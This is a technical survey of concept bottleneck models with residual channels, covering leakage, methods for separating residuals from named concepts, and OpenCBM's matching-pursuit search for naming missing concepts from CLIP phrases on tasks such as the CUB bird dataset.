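# Finding and Naming the Concepts Missing from a Concept Bottleneck Model with a Residual Channel

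## Concept bottlenecks, the concepts they omit and the residual channel

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions in two stages. It first scores the input on a fixed list of human-understandable properties, known as concepts, and then computes the prediction from those scores alone. Each score is labelled with a word or phrase, so a person can see which properties counted towards a prediction and overwrite a score that is wrong. But a useful property that is missing from the list has no proper way to influence the prediction. Many designers therefore add a residual channel, which is a second, unnamed path from the input to the prediction. This recovers accuracy but leaves part of each prediction unexplained. Researchers have since tried to shrink the unexplained part by finding the human-understandable properties inside it, naming them and moving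 them into the list.

### Predicting a bird from its attributes

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and the standard example, reviving an older idea from face and animal recognition. Its bird task uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A first map, g, scores a photograph x on 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A second map, f, predicts the species from those scores, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). In the bird model, f is a single linear layer, so each species has one weight per attribute and its total is the weighted sum of the scores.

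Suppose the list contains only "black wings", "red belly" and "short bill", and one species has weights of 2, 3 and −1 on these concepts. A photograph with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would give that species a total of 4.1. If a second species has the same wings, belly and bill but also a white ring around the eye, no choice of weights on those three concepts will separate the two species. The eye ring is a missing concept, which means a human-understandable property that helps the task but is not among the named concepts.

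Koh and colleagues either fit f on the true attribute labels, fit it on the outputs of an already trained g, or trained both maps jointly. The first two methods gave species errors of about 24%, joint training gave 19.9%, and an ordinary network without a bottleneck gave 17.5%. Joint training did best of the three partly because of leakage, which later proved awkward.

In return, the bottleneck lets people intervene by setting a concept's score by hand to see or correct its effect on the prediction. In a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, supplying the true values of two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. An intervention changes a number inside the model, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the knee itself.

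### Why concept lists come out short

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats a concept set as complete when the mutual information I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the label Y. Real concept sets are seldom complete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every property a task will need.

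Even when experts or other people have labelled the concepts, some are dropped before the model is trained. CUB came with 312 attributes, labelled by crowdworkers without birding expertise. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. This removes noise, but it also removes any attribute that only a few species share, even though such an attribute may distinguish two closely related species. The knee data lost eight of eighteen clinical findings, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the X-rays.

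A concept list can also come from a knowledge graph. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) looked up each class name in ConceptNet, an open graph of everyday facts, and collected the concepts linked to it by five relations: what the thing has, what it is, what it is part of, what it is made of and what properties it has. For "cat", these concepts include whiskers and sharp claws. The method gave 527 concepts for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. But general facts about cats may not distinguish them from the other 99 classes.

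A year later Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, had the language model GPT-3 write the list. They asked it for the most important features for recognising a class, the things commonly seen around the class, and its superclasses. They then used five filters to delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close to a class name, near-duplicates, phrases that matched hardly any training images, and phrases that the network's features could not reproduce accurately. Each filter is sensible but can remove a concept that the task needs.

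Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers and found that the field relies on a few datasets that were not built for concept supervision, and that there is no way to tell whether their concept sets are complete. Experimenters therefore often remove concepts themselves. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, cut the bird attributes from 112 to 22 and a set of animal attributes from 85 to 9, so that they knew which concepts were missing.

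### Concept scores from CLIP

Most of the methods for images use CLIP, the vision-language model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a phrase into vectors with the same number of dimensions, d. Training compares every image in a batch with every text, raising the similarity of matched pairs and lowering that of the rest. After training, the vectors for a picture of a cat and the phrase "a photo of a cat" are close together. Both encoders scale their vectors to length one, so the dot product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them (*Generative Models*, 2026).

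That gives concept scores without any labelled images. Take N phrases, encode each one, scale it to length one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix W. For an image with feature vector f, the scores are

c = W·f.

The i-th score is the dot product of f with the i-th phrase vector, or how far the image vector reaches in the direction of that phrase. Because each word is a direction in the space of image features, a missing concept can be named by finding words that point nearly the same way as a useful unnamed direction. Res-CBM, the method in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), from which the notation is taken, learns extra directions and converts them one at a time into words from a list. How well words match image features depends on the quality of CLIP's training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the match less reliable for specialist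 terms such as "blue whitish veils", a sign dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

Researchers usually judge how much a concept list leaves out by comparing the CBM with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on f. On CIFAR-100, the probe reached an accuracy of 0.701 and the ConceptNet bottleneck reached 0.600. The difference is a rough guide at best, and it can overstate or understate how much the list leaves out.

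The gap between a concept bottleneck and an unrestricted probe can overstate what the concepts miss. Oikarinen and colleagues allowed each class only 25 to 35 nonzero weights, to keep the decisions readable, and their model scored 65.1% on the same task. A classifier with the same restriction that worked directly on the image features scored 58.3%. Part of the gap may therefore come from the sparse final layer, and adding concepts would not remove that part.

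The gap between the bottleneck and the probe can also understate how much the concepts omit. Shang and colleagues point out that when W has rank d, which takes at least d phrases, the step from f to c is invertible. A linear classifier on the scores can then undo the projection and match the probe whatever the phrases mean, so a long enough list of irrelevant words would look complete.

### What the residual channel buys and what it hides

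The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues starts from a network that someone has already trained. They froze it, computed concept scores from its features and fitted a sparse linear classifier Ψc on the scores. For the hybrid version, PCBM-h, they then froze Ψc too and fitted a second linear classifier, Ψr, on the whole feature vector:

prediction = Ψc(W·f) + Ψr(f).

The second term learns to correct the first term's errors, much like a second model fitted to the residuals of a regression. Because Ψc stays fixed, deleting Ψr restores the original concept-only model. Any CBM with such an added path is called a hybrid bottleneck model.

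The results below use concept directions learned from labelled example images rather than from CLIP texts. The skin-lesion row shows AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one. The other rows show accuracy.

| Task | Named concepts | Concepts only | With residual | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 0.777 | 0.871 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 0.520 | 0.680 | 0.701 |
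| CUB birds | 112 | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.612 |
| ISIC skin lesions | 8 | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 |

The residual adds most where the concept list is least suited to the task. It adds 16 points on CIFAR-100 and two on the bird dataset. Replacing the 170 labelled concepts with CLIP phrases from ConceptNet raises the CIFAR-100 figures to 0.600 without the residual and 0.691 with it.

The high figures in the "with residual" column are weak evidence about the concepts, because a hybrid model with a useless concept list could score just as well. Both terms are linear in f, so their sum is too, and a suitable Ψr can make that sum equal any linear probe, regardless of what W contains.

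Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that, on the two CIFAR datasets, the residual mostly changed predictions in which the concept part had low confidence and was likely wrong. They also warned that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. It can also make editing the model less effective. In each of ten scenarios, one class always appeared in the training images with a misleading concept, such as a dog in every photo of a table. Deleting that concept's weight for the class and rescaling the other weights raised test accuracy by an average of 0.093 in the concept-only model but only 0.058 in the hybrid, presumably because the residual still held information about the deleted concept. In a separate set of scenarios with CLIP concepts, where 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.099 and 0.094.

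*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that a model can rely on its residual channel even when no concept is missing. For example, suppose a label is true when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the label completely, but no linear layer can compute it from them, so a model with a linear layer needs the side channel to predict the label correctly. Searching that channel for an omitted concept would be a mistake, because the limitation is in the map from concepts to label.

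### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond the concept's stated meaning, or when the residual carries information about named concepts. Koh and colleagues anticipated the second kind in 2020, when they suggested a side channel for incomplete concept sets. They warned that it would prevent clean intervention on a single concept, because the side channel might also be computing that concept. Researchers usually respond with penalties that keep the two channels separate.

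Leakage through the scores is easier to overlook. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a bottleneck whose only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so a classifier using them to tell odd digits from even ones should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A graded score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary of a concept, and those distances contain a good deal of information about the digit. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as I(y; ĉ | c), the information the graded scores ĉ provide about the label y beyond what the yes-or-no values c provide.

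In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues built data in which three independent concepts determine the label, named two of them, and gave the model one unnamed unit for the third. With joint training, the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept. Across runs it predicted that concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, where 0.5 is chance, and it sometimes carried information about the two named concepts. Without the unit, the model still predicted the label almost perfectly (0.999, against 0.875 for a network given the true values of the two named concepts), because its scores for the named concepts also carried information about the third. Adding an unnamed unit is therefore not enough to recover a missing concept, and a bottleneck can be incomplete without any visible loss of accuracy.

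Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when the concept list is incomplete, and that it does little harm if interventions still work. On the bird task with 22 concepts, a hybrid model with 500 unnamed activations beside the concepts reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a bottleneck without leakage, and it also responded well to corrections. That response depended on an extra training loss that penalises wrong predictions made after every concept is set to its true value. Large hybrids trained without this loss barely responded to corrections. The method does not name the 500 activations.

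Marcou and colleagues note that in most hybrid models, changing a named score doesn't update the residual, even where the two are correlated, so a correction can make them inconsistent. They model both jointly, so that a correction to one shifts the other. With CLIP scores, it is also unclear what value to set, since the concepts never had yes-or-no labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that an intervention in the label-free design has to replace one activation with another.

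### From an unnamed residual to a named concept

The work of moving a concept out of the residual runs in this order, with the white eye ring as the example:

1. Isolate the residual. Train or transform the channel so that it holds what the named concepts miss, and does not simply repeat wings and belly.
2. Propose a concept. Look for a direction in the residual, or a group of photographs, that accounts for errors the named concepts leave, such as confusion between the two species.
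3. Name it. Choose a phrase from a candidate list, or have a language model or a person describe what the photographs share.
4. Test the name. Check on fresh images that "white eye ring" picks out the birds that the direction picks out, and not, say, birds photographed against snow.
5. Add it. Put the phrase into the bottleneck as a new row of W and refit the classifier on the longer list.
6. Measure again. Compare accuracy from the concepts alone before and after, and count how many predictions still change when the residual is off.

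The last two steps can give conflicting results. Adding the new phrase to the concept list may raise accuracy while the residual channel still encodes the eye ring, leaving the model as dependent on that channel as before.

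## Training the residual to hold only what the named concepts miss

A residual channel is only worth searching if it is likely to hold a missing concept. The basic test compares the accuracy of the model with its concepts alone, the model with its concepts and residual, and a linear probe, all on the same images.

If switching on the residual barely raises accuracy, there is little in it to find. If the hybrid is still much less accurate than the probe, the representation holds useful information that the residual has not captured, possibly including the missing concept. The channel may be too narrow, or the training may constrain it too tightly. In the post-hoc hybrid, the gap between the hybrid and the probe is close to zero by construction.

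These three figures can't distinguish a missing concept from a named concept that the model scores badly. To tell them apart, researchers train a classifier on the true concept labels, which estimates what the list could achieve if every score were right. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports this figure for CREAM, a hybrid bottleneck model, and Marcou and colleagues report it for theirs. The first two rows below come from the CREAM experiments and the last two from Marcou and colleagues. Both groups used a network without a bottleneck in place of a linear probe.

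| Task | Named concepts | True concepts (%) | Predicted concepts only (%) | With residual (%) | No bottleneck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 8 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Birds | 112 | 100.0 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
| Birds, shortened list | 22 | 84.9 | 49.0 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| Animals, shortened list | 9 | 76.2 | 68.4 | 91.8 | 92.5 |

The clothing task is the clearest case for searching for missing concepts. Its eight concepts are broad categories such as "tops" and "shoes", so T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the same concept values. Even perfect concept scores would give only 60% accuracy, and the residual adds the other 32 points. Kalampalikis and colleagues also tried a three-layer network on the true concepts, and it did no better than the linear one, so the concept list limits accuracy, not the linear map from concepts to label.

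The true labels for all 112 bird attributes are enough to identify every species. The model without a residual reaches only 71.1% accuracy because it mispredicts attributes, so searching for a missing concept would be pointless.

The shortened bird list is harder to judge. The residual adds 19 points, but correct scores for the same 22 attributes would add 36, so the whole gain could come from compensating for bad scores. The bird labels also make the list look more informative than it is, because every photograph of a species gets the same attributes, visible or not, and so the true labels partly encode the species. Interventions provide better evidence. When Marcou and colleagues corrected all 22 concepts, their hybrid passed 90%, which is more than the true concepts can reach alone. The residual therefore adds at least five points beyond what the list can provide.

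Leakage can spoil the comparison by inflating the concepts-only accuracy. An ordinary CBM scored 91.2% on the clothing task, although its concepts allow only 60%, and it fell to about 60% when the experimenters put in the true concept values. Anyone who looked only at its gap to the network without a bottleneck would have concluded that the concept list was nearly complete. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a check for leakage, which is to shuffle the concept labels across the training images, retrain, and measure test accuracy. Shuffling makes the concepts meaningless, so accuracy should drop to chance. The label-free design of Oikarinen and colleagues failed this check, so its concepts-only accuracy is a poor guide to what its list omits.

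### What else a residual can contain

A useful residual may still duplicate the named concepts. Researchers can test for this by training a small classifier to predict each named concept from the residual alone, then comparing its accuracy on held-out images with the accuracy of always guessing the concept's more common value. If the small classifier does much better, the residual contains information about that concept, though the final classifier may not use it.

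A swap test shows whether the residual also holds what the named concepts cover. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) gave each image the concept scores of another image chosen at random. On CIFAR-100, the named concepts were the dataset's 20 superclasses, such as flowers or aquatic mammals, each of which covers five of the 100 classes. A plain hybrid scored 0.60 with each image's own concept scores and 0.59 with another image's. The residual had taken over the task, including identifying the superclass, and the named concepts contributed almost nothing.

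The residual may also correct errors in the model's scores for named concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues note that a side channel can help even when the concept list is complete, for instance when something hides part of the object. To check for this, one can supply the true concept values and measure how much the residual still improves predictions. One can also compare its gain on images with correct concept scores to its gain on images with errors. If the residual helps only on the images with errors, the remedy is a better concept predictor.

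Class identity is harder to handle because it can be mistaken for a newly discovered concept. CREAM's side channel outputs one number per class. On the clothing task, the numbers for "T-shirt", "shirt" and "ankle boot" varied a lot between images, while those for "trouser" and "dress", which the concepts already identify, were nearly constant. This variation shows which classes lack a concept. But a number that rises only for shirts just encodes the class label, and adding "shirt" to the concept list would make the explanation circular. A concept such as a white eye ring should appear in several species. Averaging a residual direction over the images of each class will show whether one class stands out or several share it.

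Some of the residual may be noise. If replacing one image's residual with another's leaves accuracy unchanged, nothing in the channel matters to the prediction. On a task of detecting smiles from seven facial attributes, CREAM's side channel was a single number with zero variance, so it held no concept to find. An easy way to test a direction that does vary is to retrain the model from a different random start. If the direction doesn't reappear, it is a poor candidate for a name.

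### Fitting the concepts first

The simplest way to separate the channels is to fit the concept classifier first and freeze it, as in the post-hoc hybrid, so that the named concepts account for as much of the signal as they can before the residual classifier is fitted. If both fits used ordinary least squares, the residual classifier's output would be uncorrelated with every named concept's score on the training data, because the first fit would already have used all the linear signal in those scores.

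The actual method doesn't guarantee this. Its concept classifier is sparse, so it leaves some of the signal in the named concepts unused, and the residual classifier can pick that signal up. A search of the residual may then turn up "red belly" again because the sparse classifier gave red bellies too little weight.

Zabounidis and colleagues used a different order of training for hybrids that learn their own residual. The final classifier receives the true concept labels during training, and its errors adjust the residual but not the concept predictor. This stops the concept scores from absorbing extra information about the task. Training also doesn't reward the residual for correcting concept errors, because the classifier only sees correct concepts. The swap test on CIFAR-100 showed that this method does not prevent copying.

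### Penalising overlap

Zabounidis and colleagues compared three additions to this training that discourage the residual from copying the concepts. One is a decorrelation penalty, which computes the covariances between concepts and residual units in each batch of images and adds their squares to the loss. Another is whitening, which transforms the concepts and residual together so that all their units are approximately uncorrelated.

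Both methods deal only with linear relationships. Suppose a residual unit is strongly positive for half of the short-billed birds, strongly negative for the other half, and near zero for all other birds. Its correlation with "short bill" is zero, but its absolute value still shows exactly which birds have short bills.

The third method penalises mutual information, which is zero only when concepts and residual are fully independent. Since nobody can compute it exactly here, a helper network q learns to predict the residual r from the concepts c, and the penalty is

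E_paired[log q(r | c)] − E_shuffled[log q(r | c)].

The first term is the average log-probability that q assigns to an image's residual given that image's concepts. The second is the same average when the concepts are paired with residuals from other images. If the concepts carry no information about the residual, the two terms are equal and the penalty is zero. The helper keeps learning to predict the residual more accurately, while the main model learns to make it harder to predict.

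The results for CIFAR-100 and the full bird list, averaged over three runs, are below.

| Task | Training | Unaltered | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No residual | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | No penalty | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Decorrelation | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
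| CIFAR-100 | Mutual information | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Birds | No residual | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| Birds | No penalty | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Birds | Decorrelation | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Birds | Whitening | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Birds | Mutual information | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-100, only the mutual-information penalty made the model use the superclasses. When given another image's superclass, the model trained with this penalty fell to 0.08 accuracy, while the linear methods left accuracy under the swap unchanged. The bird results show why correcting concepts is a weak test of separation. Whitening and mutual information both reached 0.96 with true concepts, but the whitened model still scored 0.60 with another image's concepts. The bird concept list is complete, so if the residual held only what the concepts miss, randomising it would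 not reduce accuracy. Even with the best method, randomising it cut accuracy from 0.76 to 0.44, which shows that some overlap remained.

Measuring the overlap directly is less reliable than these tests. On CIFAR-100, with 8 to 32 residual units, estimated mutual information predicted how well a model responded to true concepts (r² between 0.79 and 0.88), while correlation hardly predicted it. On the bird dataset, with eight units or fewer, correlation was the better predictor.

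A penalty can also lower accuracy when the named concepts are poor. In a version of the bird task that used the crowdworkers' noisy raw labels, the mutual-information penalty lowered accuracy from 0.76 to 0.73. Zabounidis and colleagues concluded that separation only hurts in this case, because it forces the classifier to use bad concepts.

The journal version, *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026), calls the problem concept-residual overlap and extends the experiments to celebrity faces and animals. It reports that the mutual-information penalty restores reliance on the concepts without sacrificing predictive performance. The 2023 figures were slightly less favourable, with a loss of three points on the birds and five on the knee X-rays.

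### Switching the side channel off at random

CREAM instead controls the residual by switching off the whole side channel with probability p during training, so the final classifier has to learn to predict as well as it can from the concepts alone. Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend starting from p = 0.8. On the clothing task, the model matched the accuracy of a network without a bottleneck even with p close to 1. On tasks with complete concept lists, a high p reduced accuracy slightly more. Higher values of p also made corrections to concepts more effective and increased the concepts' share of predictive power, as measured by the paper's importance score.

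Adding the side channel unexpectedly raised the accuracy of the concept scores on the birds from 85.7% to 86.8%. Kalampalikis and colleagues attribute this to easier training, because the concept scores no longer have to compensate for what the list lacks.

Random switching guarantees that the concepts work without the residual, but it does not penalise a residual that repeats them when the channel is on, which limits its use for finding missing concepts. The regularizer proposed by Debot and Marra has the same limitation. It penalises a model for relying on its side channel, but does not control what the channel contains. Eliminating unnamed content altogether can reduce performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) deleted the part of a language model's internal state that its concepts could not reconstruct, and the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing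 sensible sentence endings, levelled off at 0.31 instead of 0.36.

### Letting corrections spread to the residual

Marcou and colleagues instead keep the connection between concepts and residual, so that correcting a concept also shifts the residual. They want the residual to depend only partly on the concepts, because an independent residual would not change when a concept is corrected, and one that duplicated the concepts would add nothing.

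For each image, their model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the concept logits z_c and residual logits z_r. A logit is the number that a sigmoid function turns into a probability. The distribution has means μ_c and μ_r and a covariance matrix Σ, whose block Σ_rc describes how residual and concepts vary together. When a person corrects all the concepts, the residual follows the standard formula for a conditional Gaussian:

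z_r | z_c ~ N(μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c), Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr).

For example, the logits of one concept and one residual unit might each have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.6. The model predicts a concept logit of −1 and a residual logit of 0. If a person corrects the concept logit to 2, a change of 3, the mean of the residual logit rises by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. At that mean, the probability that the residual unit is on rises from 0.50 to 0.86. The variance of the residual logit falls from 1 to 0.64 because knowing the concept removes some uncertainty.

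The gains on the shortened bird and animal lists came with only 20 residual units. Part of the gain on birds depends on a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, which penalizes wrong predictions made after concepts are corrected. Without it, accuracy was 64.4% instead of 68.2%. The loss matters much more for larger residuals. With 500 units, correcting concepts left accuracy almost unchanged without the loss, but with it the model responded to corrections about as well as it did with 20 units.

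In his own 500-unit bird hybrid, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the final classifier with those in a model that had no residual. On average, 4.3 of the five matched when he trained the hybrid with this loss, and 2.0 matched when he trained it without the loss. Two models without a residual, trained from different random starts, shared 4.5. A model can therefore have a large unnamed channel and still weigh the named concepts much as it would without one.

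It's less clear how much the Gaussian link itself contributes. The comparisons didn't include the same hybrid with Σ_rc fixed at zero, so the gains could come mostly from the residual and the extra loss. Marcou and colleagues also point out that the predicted means of the concepts and residual can rise and fall together across images while the covariance predicted within each image stays small. Correcting a concept then hardly changes the residual, even though the two are clearly related.

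### Real concepts are seldom independent

Strict independence is also a problem for naming missing concepts because real properties of birds are correlated. Suppose 80% of short-billed birds have a white eye ring and only 20% of other birds do. A residual unit that accurately recorded the eye ring would be correlated with "short bill", so a decorrelation penalty would discourage it from doing so.

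The unit can avoid the penalty by subtracting the rate of rings expected for a bird's bill length. A ringed bird then scores 0.2 if its bill is short and 0.8 otherwise. The highest-scoring photographs will all show ringed birds with longer bills, so a person viewing them might well name the bill, or the combination of bill and ring, instead of the ring alone.

Full independence can make the residual harder to name. On CIFAR-100, a residual that is independent of the superclass but still identifies the class has to act as an index from one to five within each superclass. The same value might stand for "dolphin" among aquatic mammals and "tulip" among flowers, and no phrase describes what the two have in common. The mutual-information penalty, which gave the best separation in the swap tests, also pushes hardest towards this kind of code, and accuracy figures can't show whether the residual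 learned one.

Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of harmless leakage suggests a better target. It requires I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), which means that once the named concepts C are known, the residual R should provide about as much information about the label Y as the whole input X does. This condition allows R to be correlated with C. To test a candidate direction, a researcher can take photographs with the same values for the named concepts and check whether the direction still separates the species among them. A direction for eye rings can pass this test even if eye rings often accompany short bills, while a direction that just copies "short bill" will fail. With 22 concepts, however, few photographs will match on all of them, so the researcher would have to match on the most closely related ones.

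Espinosa Zarlenga's standard for leakage, which draws on work that includes *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026), allows some correlation between concepts. A concept's score leaks information about another concept only if it carries more than the true labels of the two concepts share. By this standard, an eye-ring direction may reveal as much about bills as real eye rings do, and any excess is leakage. But the comparison needs images labelled for eye rings, and nobody can label them until the direction has been identified as eye rings.

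## Matching leftover classifier weights to words in a list

OpenCBM (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024, *Explain via Any Concept*) uses CLIP's shared space of phrases and images to name directions in a trained classifier's weights. It expresses as much of each class's weights as possible in terms of known phrases, then searches a list for phrases that match what is left over.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes an older method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which split a class's weights into concept vectors and a residue. Each concept vector came from a separate classifier trained to detect that concept. With CLIP, a new candidate needs only one pass through the text encoder, so a search can cover thousands of phrases.

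### Splitting each class's weights

Tan and colleagues start with ResNet18, a standard image network, and add a linear layer that gives its output as many dimensions as CLIP's vectors. They then train it with two losses at once. The first is the usual classification loss. The second pulls each photograph's features towards a class prototype, which is the average of CLIP's image vectors for all the training photographs of that species:

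L = β₁·L_class + β₂·L_align, where L_align = −cos(g(x), P).

Here g(x) is the feature vector of photograph x and P is the prototype of its species. CLIP places some photographs of one species among those of another, and aligning to an averaged prototype avoids copying those mistakes. With equal weights on the two losses, aligning to prototypes gave 81.8% accuracy on the CUB birds, compared with 79.8% for aligning each photograph to its own CLIP vector. Raising β₂ to 5 gave 83.3%. This training uses only CLIP's image encoder, so any match between the new features and phrases comes from CLIP.

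The trained classifier has one weight vector v per species, and the species' total for a photograph is g(x)·v. Given known phrases with text vectors t₁ to t_k, a least-squares fit finds the coefficients α that bring the weighted sum Σαt as close as possible to v. The remainder is R = v − Σαt, and the total splits exactly:

g(x)·v = Σ α_i (g(x)·t_i) + g(x)·R.

The sum is an ordinary concept bottleneck, with a weighted score for each phrase, and the last term is a residual channel. Users can change the phrases and recompute α without retraining the network. If they keep the last term, they recover the original classifier for any choice of phrases.

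### Searching the remainder

To find missing concepts, Tan and colleagues take the remainder for one class and a candidate list, which might come from ConceptNet or a language model. They then repeat these steps:

1. Pick the candidate whose vector has the largest absolute cosine with R.
2. Find the multiple of that vector closest to R, and subtract it from R.
3. Move the phrase from the candidate list to the list of missing concepts.
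4. Stop if the squared length of R is below a chosen threshold, or if no candidates remain.

Using the absolute value allows a phrase to count against a class, as "red belly" might for a white-bellied species.

In a three-dimensional example, suppose the one known phrase is t₁ = (1, 0, 0) and a species has the weights v = (2, 1.5, 0.5). The best coefficient for t₁ is 2, which leaves R = (0, 1.5, 0.5), with a squared length of 2.5. The candidates are a = (0, 1, 0), b = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and c = (0.8, 0.6, 0).

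| Remainder | Squared length | Cosine with a | Cosine with b | Cosine with c | Pick and multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.949 | 0.822 | 0.569 | a × 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.25 | – | 0.8 | 0 | b × 0.4 |
| (0, −0.24, 0.18) | 0.09 | – | – | −0.48 | stop, if the threshold is 0.1 |

Each pick removes a share of the squared length equal to the square of its cosine. The cosine of a is 0.949, so a removes 90% and leaves a squared length of 0.25. A phrase with a cosine of 0.2 would account for only 4% of the remainder, even if it were the best match in the list, so the cosine is worth reporting beside every proposed name.

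This is a version of matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm from 1993 that approximates a signal as a weighted sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Finding the best small set of items is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case, so matching pursuit picks the single best item at each step.

That shortcut can favour vague names. Suppose a remainder of (1, 1) is the sum of two specific properties, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the list also contains a vaguer phrase, (0.8, 0.6). The vague phrase has a cosine of 0.99 with the remainder, while each specific property has 0.71. The search therefore picks the vague phrase, which leaves a new remainder with a squared length of only 0.04, and may stop there. For example, it could choose "small songbird" instead of "white eye ring" and "olive back".

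The stopping rule also has a weakness, because it measures the size of the leftover weights, not their effect on predictions. In the three-dimensional example, the final remainder adds nothing to the total for a photograph with features (0, 0.6, 0.8), but adds 0.3 for one with features (0, −0.8, 0.6). Adding the same vector to every species' weights would not change any prediction, but it would change every remainder, and the search might then return a word such as "bird" that applies to all 200 species. Subtracting the average weight vector from each species' weights before the search would prevent this.

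### Refitting the coefficients after each pick

In the example, the search set the coefficient of a to 1.5 before considering b. The two vectors overlap, so 1.5 is too large once b is included. Refitting all the coefficients after the second pick gives 1.125 for a and 0.625 for b, and the remainder drops from 0.09 to zero. This variant, called orthogonal matching pursuit, takes more computation but often gives a better approximation with the same number of items.

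Ordinary matching pursuit can correct the coefficient more slowly by picking a again with a multiple of −0.24. OpenCBM's search can't, because it removes each phrase from the list once picked. With a threshold of 0.05, it would then pick c with a multiple of −0.144, even though c had a positive cosine with the original remainder. With refitting, the search would not have needed c. A person reading the output would see c as a third missing concept that counts against the species, when it only compensated for a's coefficient being too large.

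Refitting can also change the coefficients of the known concepts. If only c is added and t₁'s coefficient can change, the best fit has coefficients of 2.5 for c and 0 for t₁. The squared length of the remainder is then 0.25, the same as after adding a. So a and c account for the weights equally well, but adding a leaves t₁ as important as before, while adding c makes it irrelevant. The cosines of 0.949 and 0.569 don't show this tie because they compare each candidate with R while holding t₁ fixed.

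After enlarging the set, Tan and colleagues can recompute all the coefficients with their original least-squares fit, and they show that the coefficients of existing phrases change when new phrases are added. This refit corrects the coefficients but doesn't change which phrases were chosen. In the example, c would stay in the list even though t₁, a and b already reproduce v exactly, and a phrase that the search did not select would stay out.

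### Evidence from the bird task

OpenCBM reaches 83.3% accuracy on CUB, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary ResNet18 with the same added layer, 75.5% for a linear probe on CLIP's own features, and 74.3% for the label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues. Aligning features to CLIP's prototypes therefore helps a small network recognise birds. But the 83.3% was measured with the remainder included, so, as with the post-hoc hybrid, it is not evidence that the phrases are right. The nine-point lead over the label-free bottleneck is not a like-for-like comparison either, because that model predicts from its concepts alone. The relevant figure for the phrases is the accuracy without the remainder, which Tan and colleagues measured for phrase lists of increasing size.

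Tan and colleagues also tested whether the retrained network uses the directions of text vectors. For each of the 200 species, they took the text vector of its name, subtracted the best-fitting multiple of it from the classifier's weights, and checked the accuracy for that species. Accuracy fell for an average of 173.6 species across three trained models. They attribute the exceptions to CLIP, since even a larger version correctly matches only 50.54% of the birds to their species names.

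The result is good evidence that species names point in useful directions, but the test is easy because training pulled each species towards its own CLIP prototype, and the species' name is the phrase most likely to lie near that prototype. A phrase for one body part could be much less reliable. A comparison with the effect of removing an unrelated phrase of the same size would also make the test more convincing.

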